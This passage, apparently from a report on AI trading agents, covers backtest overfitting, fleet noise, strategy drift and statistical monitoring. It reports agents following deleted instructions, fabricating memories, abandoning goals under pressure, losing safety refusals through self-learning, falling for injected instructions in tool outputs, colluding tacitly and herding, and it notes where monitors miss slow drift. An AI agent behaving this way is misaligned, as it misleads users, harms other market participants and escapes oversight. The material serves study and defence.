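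Gencay applied this test to an agent built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which composed 100 strategies for US stocks. The best had a ratio of 1.69 over 2017–2021, against 1.15 for holding the stocks. After 102 recorded trials, the bar was 1.21. Ignoring the adjustment in the denominator, (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07, which gives a deflated value of 0.86, so the strategy failed. Over 2022–2025 its ratio was 0.18, against 0.60 for holding the stocks. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did no better. The result comes from one researcher testing his own system, but his own trading rules also failed similar tests.

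When a trading record is short and many strategies have been tried, the Sharpe ratio needed to pass can be unrealistically high. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), 545 recorded trials and 139 test days gave a threshold of 0.26 per day, or roughly 4 a year. Hardly any honest strategy would pass. It is reasonable to judge the evidence for the failing strategies too weak, but the strategies could still be good. *Backtesting* (2015) argues against the shortcut of halving every reported Sharpe ratio, because a proper correction cuts marginal ratios heavily and the highest ones only moderately.

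*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) describes a measure of the same name, which tests the process used to select a strategy rather than the strategy itself. In Gencay's version, a program cuts the history into 16 blocks and takes every way of choosing eight of them, which gives 12,870 splits. For each split, it finds the best strategy on the chosen eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight. The probability is the share of splits in which that strategy does no better than the median on the other eight blocks. For a search across 39 funds, Gencay got 0.80, and the winner's ratio did fall, from 0.37 to −0.23. The search that produced the 1.69 strategy scored only 0.01, but that low score means little because its winner kept its rank among strategies that mostly lost money.

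Both corrections depend on an honest record of the trials, and neither catches leaked information. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated value of 1.00, so the correction did not catch it. A Sharpe ratio that high makes the cheating easy to spot, but leakage from a language model's training data is not so obvious.

To test whether such corrections improve decisions, Zheng hid five strategies with a real edge among 35 worthless ones. When the edge was weak, the strategy with the best past result was worthless 24% to 59% of the time. Zheng then required candidates to pass four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. This did better than rejecting candidates at random at the same rate, but it led to an adoption in fewer than 5% of runs. When the edge was weakest, 40% of the adopted strategies were still worthless.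 AllPath made 56 revisions in five weeks, but an agent held to this standard would make very few on grounds of profit.

### How much noise a real fleet produces

In its second fleet, which traded mostly on paper accounts, the DX Research Group measured how much results varied by chance. Barton and colleagues report that byte-identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart in profit and loss. If a new template had beaten the old one by $2,000, that would therefore not have shown that it was better.

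Timing alone could turn a profit into a loss. The laboratory ran identical setups on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in each of the three pairs it reports, one run made money and the other lost money: −$88 against +$21, +$17 against −$38, and +$9 against −$75. The amounts are small, but most of the effects the laboratory was trying to compare were even smaller.

The laboratory had thousands of trades but fewer independent observations, because positions opened on the same day rise and fall with the same market. When it counted each position as a separate observation, its uncertainty intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow, which is equivalent to claiming about six times as much evidence as it had (2.5² = 6.25). It now counts each day as one observation. A user who sees 60 trades from ten trading days has closer to ten independent observations.

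Repeated checking also made results misleading. One of the laboratory's p-values (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) started at 0.0067, rose to 0.19 and fell back to 0.0277 as data came in. Someone who stopped at the first reading would have announced a discovery. An agent that reviews its results every night and acts when they look convincing runs a similar risk.

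The laboratory retracted three findings. One was an apparent edge from a price lag in certain markets, which turned out to be a timestamp error. The other two were each a claim that one group of agents was the only profitable one. These did not hold up when the researchers checked which days each group had traded, a check that a user could easily forget when comparing March's strategy with April's. In the final analysis, no trading style, template or cohort had a profit that the researchers could distinguish from zero. An agent's rank in one period barely predicted its rank in the next (a correlation of 0.018).

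### Changes that need no trading results

Some changes, however, are obviously right, and it doesn't take 43 years of data to see that. Suppose a program reads position limits as fractions, and an agent that means 5% writes 5, which the program takes as 500%. Correcting the error is right even if the oversized positions made money. In a real case from the DX fleet, 24 of 35 new positions in one 48-hour window had no protective order because the software had hit a quota and could not retry.

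Overseers can judge a change without relying on profit when they have another standard, such as the mandate, the agent's own written plan or arithmetic. Code can grade some trades against these standards. Overseers can also assess behaviour much sooner than profit. Barton and colleagues found that they could tell within a day what their agents tended to pick, while outcomes took weeks.

Risk falls in between. Sixty independent daily returns are enough to estimate volatility to within about 9% (1 ÷ √120), though extreme returns widen that margin. If a revision doubles an account's volatility, the user can find out within weeks. A very large loss is also informative. If a strategy that should move by 4.3% in a typical month loses 30%, it is almost certainly not the strategy the user thought they had.

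Occasionally a change affects returns enough for the effect to be detected. Barton and colleagues compared the returns on 6,400 closed positions with what each would have earned under a fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Over less than seven weeks of trading, the rule would have added 0.39% per position, with an interval from 0.21% to 0.57%. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced liquidations, so the rule mostly corrected the fleet's excessive leverage. The fleet would still not have been profitable. A single user with a few unleveraged stocks doesn't have thousands of positions to compare or such an expensive fault to correct.

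The reply also applies to fewer changes than it first seems to. If the mandate requires a stop and the agent has none, adding one is clearly right, but choosing whether to set it at $170 or $150 raises the question about returns again. An agent can also present a bet as a repair, for example by saying "the stop was too close to the market" when its only evidence is a month in which the price happened to recover.

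The two parts of that revision therefore need different checks. A reviewer can calculate that the planned loss rises from $1,200 to $2,000 and compare this with the mandate before the new stop takes effect. Testing whether the lower stop will earn more could take longer than the user will live, so a good month does not justify the extra risk.

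## How learned behaviour departs from what the user asked for

A reviewer can compare a new stop with the mandate only if the agent proposes one, and agents can also depart from what their users asked for without proposing anything. An agent may keep following an instruction that its user has deleted, or give up a goal after receiving enough messages against it. It may become less cautious as it learns to complete more tasks. It may also find a source of profit that harms other people and that its user never thought to forbid. Strategy drift means any departure of an agent's behaviour from the mandate, in one step or many.

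The evidence on deleted instructions comes from one operator's logs, mostly of paper trading accounts. The evidence on goals, safeguards and collusion comes from simulations and laboratory tests, many of them outside finance. None of it measures how often agents in ordinary brokerage accounts depart from what their users asked for.

The user's request can also be unclear. In the DX Research Group's two fleets, a user's written instructions sometimes conflicted with the slider for how often to trade. Barton and colleagues report that the slider took precedence in the first fleet. At the lowest activity setting, insistent text raised the trading rate only from 1.51% of turns to 3.95%. In the second fleet, the text routinely took precedence, and agents traded far more often than the slider allowed. A user who sets the slider to its minimum and writes "buy every breakout" has given two incompatible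 instructions, and someone has to decide which one counts before judging whether the agent has drifted.

### Old instructions that survive in memory

An agent can keep following an instruction even after the user clearly withdraws it by deleting the text. One agent in the second DX fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions based on strategy text that was no longer in its settings, and was still citing that text three weeks later. Barton and colleagues treat this as a memory problem, which suggests that the agent had copied the instruction into its notes before the deletion. This was one agent out of more than 500, so the case doesn't show how common the failure is.

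The same thing could happen to a user who rejects a revision. If the user refuses to let the stop move from $170 to $150, the lesson behind the proposal may stay in the agent's notes and still influence any sale the language model decides on. To remove an instruction completely, the software has to find every note that repeats it and every trigger the agent set because of it.

Keeping the notes short does not reliably clean them up. The second fleet's agents performed 77,269 memory operations, and 66% of these were compactions, in which the model rewrites its notes to save space. The file got longer in 40% of the compactions, or roughly 20,000 times. Each rewrite can also change the meaning, for instance by shortening "buy after earnings, but only if debt has fallen" to "buy after earnings".

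Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to have worse results (a correlation of −0.20, with a p-value of 0.002). This doesn't show that the writing caused the losses, because an agent that is losing money has more to write about, and an agent that trades a lot writes more notes and pays more fees. The correlation is also weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the agents' ranking. A better test would run identical agents with and without memory. The closest to this is the rerun of 20 STEWARD mornings, where removing the memory barely changed the decisions.

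Agents' memories include some events that never happened. Agents in the second fleet claimed to have earned funding payments, although the simulation paid none. In the first fleet, which traded real ETH, the laboratory found fabrication in 13.3% of trades at the start and 6.1% three weeks later. The rate for decisions to do nothing stayed between 41% and 54%. If an agent saves an invented fact, it will appear in the next day's prompt as part of the record.

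Accurate memories can mislead an agent too. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the highest-rated kind of action would be wrong. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models of the time chose actions that had scored well before but now harmed the user or the business. They never made such choices without the memory. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide independently cut the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

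These researchers also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved well until round 60, then abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A trading agent gets this kind of feedback constantly. If it holds a stock through a dip against instructions and the price recovers, the profit rewards it for disobeying.

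### Pressure to abandon a goal

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models keep to a goal under pressure to pursue another. Each model managed a simulated stock portfolio, quarter by quarter. Its standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and the two goals required different stocks. The model then received, over 30 quarters, news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all of which favoured the other goal but never told it to switch.

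The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget in the right stocks without pressure − share with pressure

A model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. A model that did no worse under pressure scored zero. The researchers ran each test 20 times on four models.

When the instructions stated the goal only once, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The models drifted much less when the instructions said the stated goal was their only one and told them to spend the entire budget on it. They drifted most under pressure that appealed to their helpfulness, such as an email about a pension fund that needed higher returns.

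The models had more trouble with a temporary goal in another test, which required them to pursue profit until the fund met a target and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but after the longest profit phases it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Across the models, failures to sell were larger than wrong purchases. A feed of trades would not show these failures to sell, just as it would not show the lowered stop.

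To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so the amount of text after the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the models' replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

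Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same simulation with a profit goal. The models kept to the goal for all 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and asked it to continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini kept drifting. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a longer test that included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The other models mostly recognised the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones.

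Trading agents pass on records of this kind whenever their model changes. For example, when STEWARD falls back on another vendor's model, the replacement reads the same notes and trading history. A better model may therefore continue a worse one's mistakes. However, the simulation passed on the full transcript, while trading agents usually pass on summaries, and nobody has shown whether summaries carry over more or less of the drift than full transcripts do.

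In one of these tests, which resembles the case of the deleted strategy, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to call for low emissions and left its history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did. So a record of past behaviour can be enough to keep a model following an old instruction, even with no copy of the text in its notes.

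Some apparent drift was a response to vague instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told in the prompt that the budget included shares it already held. A user who changes a mandate should likewise specify what to do with existing positions.

Both studies made models choose between two opposed goals under sustained pressure, conditions that are harsher and simpler than most trading. In a simulated emergency room, the newer models recovered from inherited drift more easily than they had in the stock simulation. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models, because the best model they tested already came close to a perfect score. Developers have also released stronger models since the 2026 tests, so these results are better evidence of how drift arises than of how much a user should expect today.

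### Learning that weakens safeguards

An agent can also become less safe while learning from harmless work. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, an optimiser rearranged the steps of a coding system to raise its test scores, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

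*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports of such erosion of caution whether agents change their model, memory, tools or workflow. Almost all the cases involve text or code. The exception is an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. These results don't transfer directly to trading, where caution mostly means respecting a limit on losses. An agent could become more willing to write malware and still sell when the price reaches its loss limit of $170.

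Agents that have not modified themselves also fail safety tests, so self-modified agents need to be compared with the originals. *SEABench* (2026) used an automated search for tasks that expose unsafe behaviour. Across all the tasks the search tried, self-modified agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%), and the originals failed 833 times (24%). Because the search targeted failures, both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

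The evidence closest to trading comes from simulated banking. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, let agents learn from harmless tasks such as paying bills, then tested them on new versions of those tasks. In some tests, the bank's tools returned text containing an attacker's instructions, such as to send money elsewhere. The agents had no special defence against this, so the failure rates are high throughout.

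One learning method, SkillOpt, writes its lessons into a document of skills. It raised the share of harmless tasks completed correctly from 74.1% to 83.7%. Under attack, however, the share of cases with an unauthorised change to the account rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. Li and Zhu explain part of this by splitting the attacker's success rate in two:

attack success = share of cases where the agent reads the attack × share of those where the attack works

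After learning, the agent's overall rate of falling for attacks rose from about 50% to 53%. It became slightly harder to fool, falling for 56.2% of the attacks it encountered, down from 60.5%. But it also learned to check transaction histories and linked files before acting, and some of those contained attacks, so the share of cases in which it encountered an attack rose from 82.0% to 94.3%. A trading agent that learns to read more news before each order could have the same problem.

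ReasoningBank, a method that stores lessons and retrieves the most relevant ones, raised task completion further, to 85.9%, but raised unauthorised changes only to 59.5%. An agent can therefore learn without becoming much less safe. The averages also don't show that SkillOpt broke 10 cases that the original agent got right, while correcting 23 that it got wrong. A few of those reversals could be due to chance, because the original agent's results also varied between runs.

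An optimiser that selects strategies only for profit can choose one that breaks a user's limit on losses, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same risk for self-modifying agents in general. Overlapping safeguards are especially easy to lose. In simulations outside finance, *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found that removing one safeguard causes almost no visible harm while another still works. A trading agent with a stop on each stock and a limit on the account's total loss could drop the stops and show no larger breach until the account limit also failed.

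Attackers can exploit an agent's ability to learn. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single malicious instruction can do lasting damage if the agent writes it into memory or builds it into a new tool. In an agent that doesn't learn, the same instruction would usually affect only one task. The argument covers self-modifying agents in general and includes no estimate of the risk in trading.

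### Collusion that nobody programmed

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still profit in a way that its user never requested. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and each share they buy pushes the price up by $1. If they buy x₁ and x₂ shares, the first trader's profit is

profit = x₁ × (10 − x₁ − x₂)

If the traders compete, each buys 3.33 shares and earns $11.11. If both buy only 2.5, each earns $12.50. But each then has an incentive to buy more, since buying 3.75 while the other buys 2.5 earns $14.06. Collusion means that something keeps both of them at 2.5. The people who sell to them then receive a lower price. The price also becomes less informative, since it rises by only $5 of the $10 instead of $6.67.

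Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a richer version of this market in a working paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They replaced the informed traders with reinforcement-learning programs that could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more as a result.

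These programs use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each order size earns in each situation. After every trade it updates the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + β × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and β is the weight on future profits. The program usually places the order with the highest Q. It sometimes tries another at random, but less often as learning continues.

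Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways this leads to collusive profits. In one, the programs learn to punish each other. If one of them buys too much, the price moves further than usual, and the others respond by trading aggressively for a while. In the example above, buying too much earns a program an extra $1.56 once, but each round of normal competition that follows costs it $1.39, so two such rounds outweigh the gain. This works only in a market without much random trading, where the programs can tell from an unusual price that one of them bought too much.

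The other mechanism is a flaw in the learning, and it can operate where random trading hides what each program does. Suppose a large order earns $11 on average, with wide swings, and a small order earns a steady $10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on the future, a single loss of $9 on the large order cuts its estimate from 11 to 9 (0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 9). The program then switches to small orders and seldom places the large ones that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit of $31 would have raised the estimate to 13, but the program would have kept placing large orders until ordinary results lowered it again. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on large orders, because random price moves affect them more. If every program learns this way, they all trade cautiously and each profits from the others' caution, without any punishment.

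An agent rewarded for profit could learn to manipulate prices if doing so is profitable and nothing in its design prevents it.

Retail agents seem unlikely to learn to collude soon. The simulated traders all use the same kind of algorithm in a market with fixed rules, while real traders use different software, come and go, and change their methods. The language-model agents described earlier also learn mostly from written notes, and no one has shown that learning from notes leads to collusion. The DX fleets show no sign of collusive profits, since only 16.2% of the first fleet's vaults finished with a profit and the second fleet lost money.

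Learning time is another obstacle. Simulations of this kind often need a million rounds or more before the programs' behaviour settles. A million rounds would take about ten years at one round per minute of the US trading day, or about 4,000 years at one round per trading day. Developers can shorten this by training programs against each other in a simulator, but the behaviour learned there may not persist against unfamiliar rivals.

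Restraint is also harder to sustain when more traders compete. With two traders in the example above, a trader who breaks ranks raises its profit by 12.5%. With ten, it could roughly triple its profit, from $2.50 to $7.56. This objection applies mainly to collusion by punishment, because collusion through biased learning doesn't depend on traders passing up a short-term gain. Overall, collusion looks more plausible among a few professional firms that trade the same thinly traded asset for years than among retail customers who each hold a few large stocks.

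### Many agents making the same trade

Agents can harm other people without colluding if enough of them do the same thing at once. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45%) in DX Terminal Pro, which trade real ETH, bought a memecoin called FEET within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. The agents also left another token, POOPCOIN, together, in 438 sales that were typically less than ten seconds apart. In a market that small, later sellers get worse prices than the first.

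The agents' portfolios also became more alike. Barton and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens two vaults both held by the number at least one of them held. Two vaults with five tokens each score 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three. The average across the fleet rose from 0.304 to 0.473 during the 21 days. The rules may have caused part of this rise, because the tournament periodically eliminated the weakest token, and portfolios overlap more when there are fewer tokens to choose from. The agents also did not always trade in the same direction, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods that contained both purchases and sales.

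This herding did not require any learning, because every vault ran the same frozen model with the same prompt template. The layout of a shared screen can also influence which assets a fleet trades. Agents in the second fleet saw a leaderboard of the top three rising assets, the top three falling ones and the top three by trading volume. They opened 46.5% of their new positions in these nine assets, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. They picked the third-ranked riser 1.75 times as often as they would have without the cut-off after third place, although the fourth-ranked one, which they could not see, had been doing about as well. Most of the accounts in this fleet traded simulated money, so their orders could not move the real price.

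Learning could make herding worse. Suppose 1,000 users each hold 40 shares of a small company that normally trades 100,000 shares a day. Their agents all study the same month of dips and recoveries, and all lower their stops to $150. If the price reaches $150, the agents try to sell 40,000 shares at once, or 40% of a normal day's volume. Each user's planned loss of $2,000 assumed a sale at $150, but their agents' combined selling may push the price well below that and trigger other people's stops.

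In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, also warned that firms relying on similar models and data could take increasingly similar positions and then react to stress in the same way, which would amplify a shock. The committee was mainly concerned with large financial institutions. The DX record shows the pattern in a small and unusual retail market, so it is evidence for the mechanism but not for a threat to the wider system.

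Asking each user to approve the new stop would not solve this. A user has the authority to accept a larger loss on their own shares, but not on those of other shareholders who have to sell at the lower price. The user also lacks the necessary information, because the revision shows only one agent's stop and not the other 999. User approval is even less effective against collusion, which harms the people on the other side of the trade, because a user who fully understood it might still approve it for the profit.

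## How an unannounced change of strategy can be detected

A user cannot approve a change that arrives without a revision, such as an update to a model that keeps the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To catch such changes, someone has to know how the agent normally trades and notice when it starts to trade differently.

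### What counts as normal

A behavioural baseline is a record of how the agent traded during a period the user was content with. Five measures cover most of what a user would care about:

- Turnover is the value of all trades in a period divided by the average value of the account.
- Holding time runs from the opening of a position to its close.
- Leverage is the total value of the positions divided by the value of the account.
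- Concentration is the sum of the squared portfolio shares. Ten equal holdings score 0.1 and a single holding scores 1.
- The long share is the proportion of new positions that gain when the price rises.

The baseline should come from the agent itself, because agents differ a lot. In the DX Research Group's second fleet, which traded mostly on paper accounts, Barton and colleagues found that fixed differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in the leverage they chose. The fleet opened about 78% of its positions long, compared with 60% for human retail traders on the same exchange. But the median holding times were nearly identical, at 2.05 and 2.18 hours, so a monitor that tracked only holding time could barely have distinguished the agents from people.

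Leverage needs a precise definition because an agent can apply high leverage to a small part of its money. The median leverage that agents in this fleet chose for a position was 5.0, but the median ratio of position value to account value was only about 0.1. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of language models that trade options, tracks both the size of each trade and the total exposure carried into the next session. Repeatedly adding to positions can push the total above the initial allocation even if each trade looks normal.

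The next step is to measure how far recent behaviour is from the baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) lists the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test among the standard methods. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = the largest value of |F(v) − G(v)| over all v

F(v) is the share of baseline observations at or below v, G(v) is the same share for recent observations, and D is the largest gap between the two. Suppose an agent used to close 90% of its positions within a day and now closes 70%, as it might after lowering its stops. If that is the largest gap, D is 0.20. With 200 baseline trades and 50 recent ones, D must exceed about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, so this gap is not yet enough evidence of a change. With 100 recent trades, the threshold falls to 0.17 and the same gap is significant. Both thresholds assume that trades are independent, but trades on the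 same day are not.

Some monitors combine several measures into one score. *Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12, including how often an agent uses each tool and which values it enters. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, averages four scores from 0 to 1 for stability of style, consistency of turnover, adherence to signals and alignment with the mandate. If the average falls below 0.7, the system warns the agent and halves the largest change it may make to any holding. But an agent that scores 1 on the first three and 0 on the mandate averages 0.75, so it gets no warning. A separate alarm for the mandate would serve users better.

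### Adding up small deviations

A single comparison works poorly for small changes, because each day's reading could be chance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's reading, measured in standard deviations above the baseline average. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the monitor should catch quickly. S stays near zero when readings are ordinary, because k is subtracted every day and S cannot go negative. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h.

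Take an agent whose leverage has averaged 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4 from day to day. A new lesson in its memory then pushes the average to about 2.4, so a 10% fall in its holdings costs a $10,000 account about $2,400 instead of $2,000. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten days of invented readings give:

| Day | Leverage | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
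| 3 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.50 | 5.75 |

The alarm is triggered on day 10. A simpler rule, which flags any day when leverage is more than three standard deviations from its average, would not have flagged any day because leverage never exceeded 3.2.

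A ten-day wait for detection is typical. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, gives average waits for a two-sided version, which runs a second sum to catch falls. With the same k and h, this version takes an average of 10.4 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the three-standard-deviation rule. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the waits are 38 and 155 readings. The three-standard-deviation rule is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations (2.0 readings against 2.6), so quality engineers often run both.

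The choice of h trades false alarms against delay. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average wait in a one-sided test:

average wait = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

where b = h + 1.166 and Δ is the true shift minus k. If Δ is zero, the wait is b². A two-sided test gives false alarms twice as often. For a two-sided test with k = 0.5, this works out as follows:

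| h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 0.5 | Days to detect a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 17 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 169 | 27 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 38 | 10.3 |
| 8 | about 9,600 | 84 | 16.3 |

At h = 5, these figures are within 1% of the textbook's. Raising h from 4 to 5 cuts false alarms by almost two thirds but delays detection of the larger shift by two days.

A user with one agent could tolerate a false alarm every 15 months. But if the user watches all five measures and they vary independently, there will be a false alarm about every three months. A broker that ran one such test on each of 150,000 agents would get over 300 false alarms a day. At h = 8 it would get about 16 a day, but would take 16 days to notice the change in the example.

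After a known event, such as an announced model update, the monitor can start S at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook, this cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

These figures are optimistic for trading. *Sequential methodology for signaling business cycle turning points* points out that such charts assume independent or weakly dependent readings with a known distribution. If an agent holds its positions for weeks, its leverage changes little from day to day, and one unusual purchase can produce a run of high readings that the test counts as separate evidence. The baseline average is also an estimate. If it is calculated from 25 independent days, it will typically be off by 0.2 standard deviations, and an error of that size cuts the time between false alarms at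 h = 5 from 469 days to about 190. It is safer to set h by running the test on a long stretch of the agent's own history and counting the alarms.

Agents that adapt are harder to monitor. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while a moving baseline can miss slow change because it adjusts to it. An agent that raises its leverage by 1% a week doubles it in about 70 weeks, and a monitor that compares it only with the past month may never raise an alarm. I think the baseline should stay fixed until the user accepts the new behaviour. This produces more alarms, but some will flag changes the user would have wanted to know about.

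### Why profit reacts late

The same test works on profits, but much more slowly. The statistician Emmanuel Yashchin and colleagues showed that a CUSUM can detect in 40 months that a fund manager is no longer beating the benchmark. This is much faster than the 40 years people often quote for judging a manager, but far too slow to protect a user from a change made last week.

The delay arises because profits are noisy. Suppose a change lowers a strategy's annual return by 10 percentage points, and its annual volatility is 15%. The average daily profit then falls by 0.04 of a daily standard deviation. If k is half of that and h gives the same rate of false alarms as the one-sided leverage test above, Siegmund's formula gives a wait of about 460 trading days, compared with ten for the leverage test.

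A profit monitor can also miss a change completely. If an agent has no edge and doubles its leverage, its average profit before costs stays at zero while its possible losses double.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

Most of these measures would miss the lowered stop from the opening example until the price fell below $170. A developer can look for such changes by giving the agent saved scenarios and checking whether its answers have changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple statistic for this:

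D = the share of inputs x for which the new version's outcome differs from the old version's

If D is above zero, it identifies the scenarios that a person should inspect. D cannot detect a change within the same type of outcome. If the developer records only "buy", "sell" or "hold", D remains zero when an agent that used to sell 10 shares now sells 40. The recorded outcome therefore has to include the asset and the size of the trade.

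This comparison is difficult because language models can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites older tests in which the same version of GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time, and the same version of GPT-4 did so 7.0% of the time. Trading choices can vary far more. The DX Research Group gave models 280 recorded trading situations three times each and removed the option to do nothing. Barton and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and the two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90 to 95%.

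These rates cover three attempts, but a developer comparing an old version with a new one may make only two. If the three answers are not all the same, either two or all three of the possible pairs disagree. Two runs of an unchanged Claude Fable 5 would therefore disagree in 23% to 35% of situations, and two runs of an unchanged Qwen3.7 model in 60% to 95%. If 80% of the choices changed when a developer reran the scenarios after an update, this would suggest a real change in an agent built on Claude but could be ordinary variation in one built on Qwen.

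The test probably exaggerates the variation in normal trading, because it forced models to pick something even when they would have preferred to do nothing. The varying choices did no measurable harm, since on average they ranked close to random picks. The strategies were loosely worded, so several trades could satisfy the same instruction. The result is therefore more useful for judging how hard it is to tell whether a model has changed than for judging which model trades better.

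A detector has to compare how often the original and current agents make each choice, which means running every scenario many times. Suppose that, with the stock at $165, the original agent sold in 18 of 20 runs and the current one sells in 9 of 20. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Three runs of each agent would have been too few for the developer to tell whether the strategy had changed.

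Agents whose rules run as ordinary code are easier to check, because the same rules and inputs give the same trading order every time. A language model that writes the code can still produce different code on each attempt. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) had six models write trading strategies as code and describes each model as having a stable "trading frequency fingerprint". But the middle half of the strategies ranged from about 50 to 250 trades over five years, and the models had similar medians, so trading frequency would not reliably reveal that one model had replaced another.

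The choice of scenarios matters as much as the statistics. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for coding agents, scores each prompt by its similarity to a small set of reference texts. During development, its score for ranking drifted cases above normal ones rose from 0.51, about the same as guessing, to 0.92 out of 1, and the design of the reference set mattered most. Similarly, a set of trading scenarios in which no stock ever falls to $165 will not reveal the lowered stop. *RADE* recommends keeping a permanent set and adding a new one at each update.

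An agent's strategy can change even when its pattern of choices stays stable. *Recursive Governance* gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which someone could later exploit. It proposes also monitoring the agent's stated reasoning, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how the agent decides. The proxy is even weaker for trading agents, since the DX agents sometimes invented the facts they cited.

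### A changed market or a changed agent

Most of the baseline measures also change when the market moves. Suppose an account worth $10,000 holds $20,000 of positions, so its leverage is 2.0. If the positions fall by 10%, they are worth $18,000 and the account $8,000, so leverage rises to 2.25 without any trades. That rise is more than half a standard deviation in the example above, and if it persisted, the CUSUM would raise an alarm within a few weeks on average.

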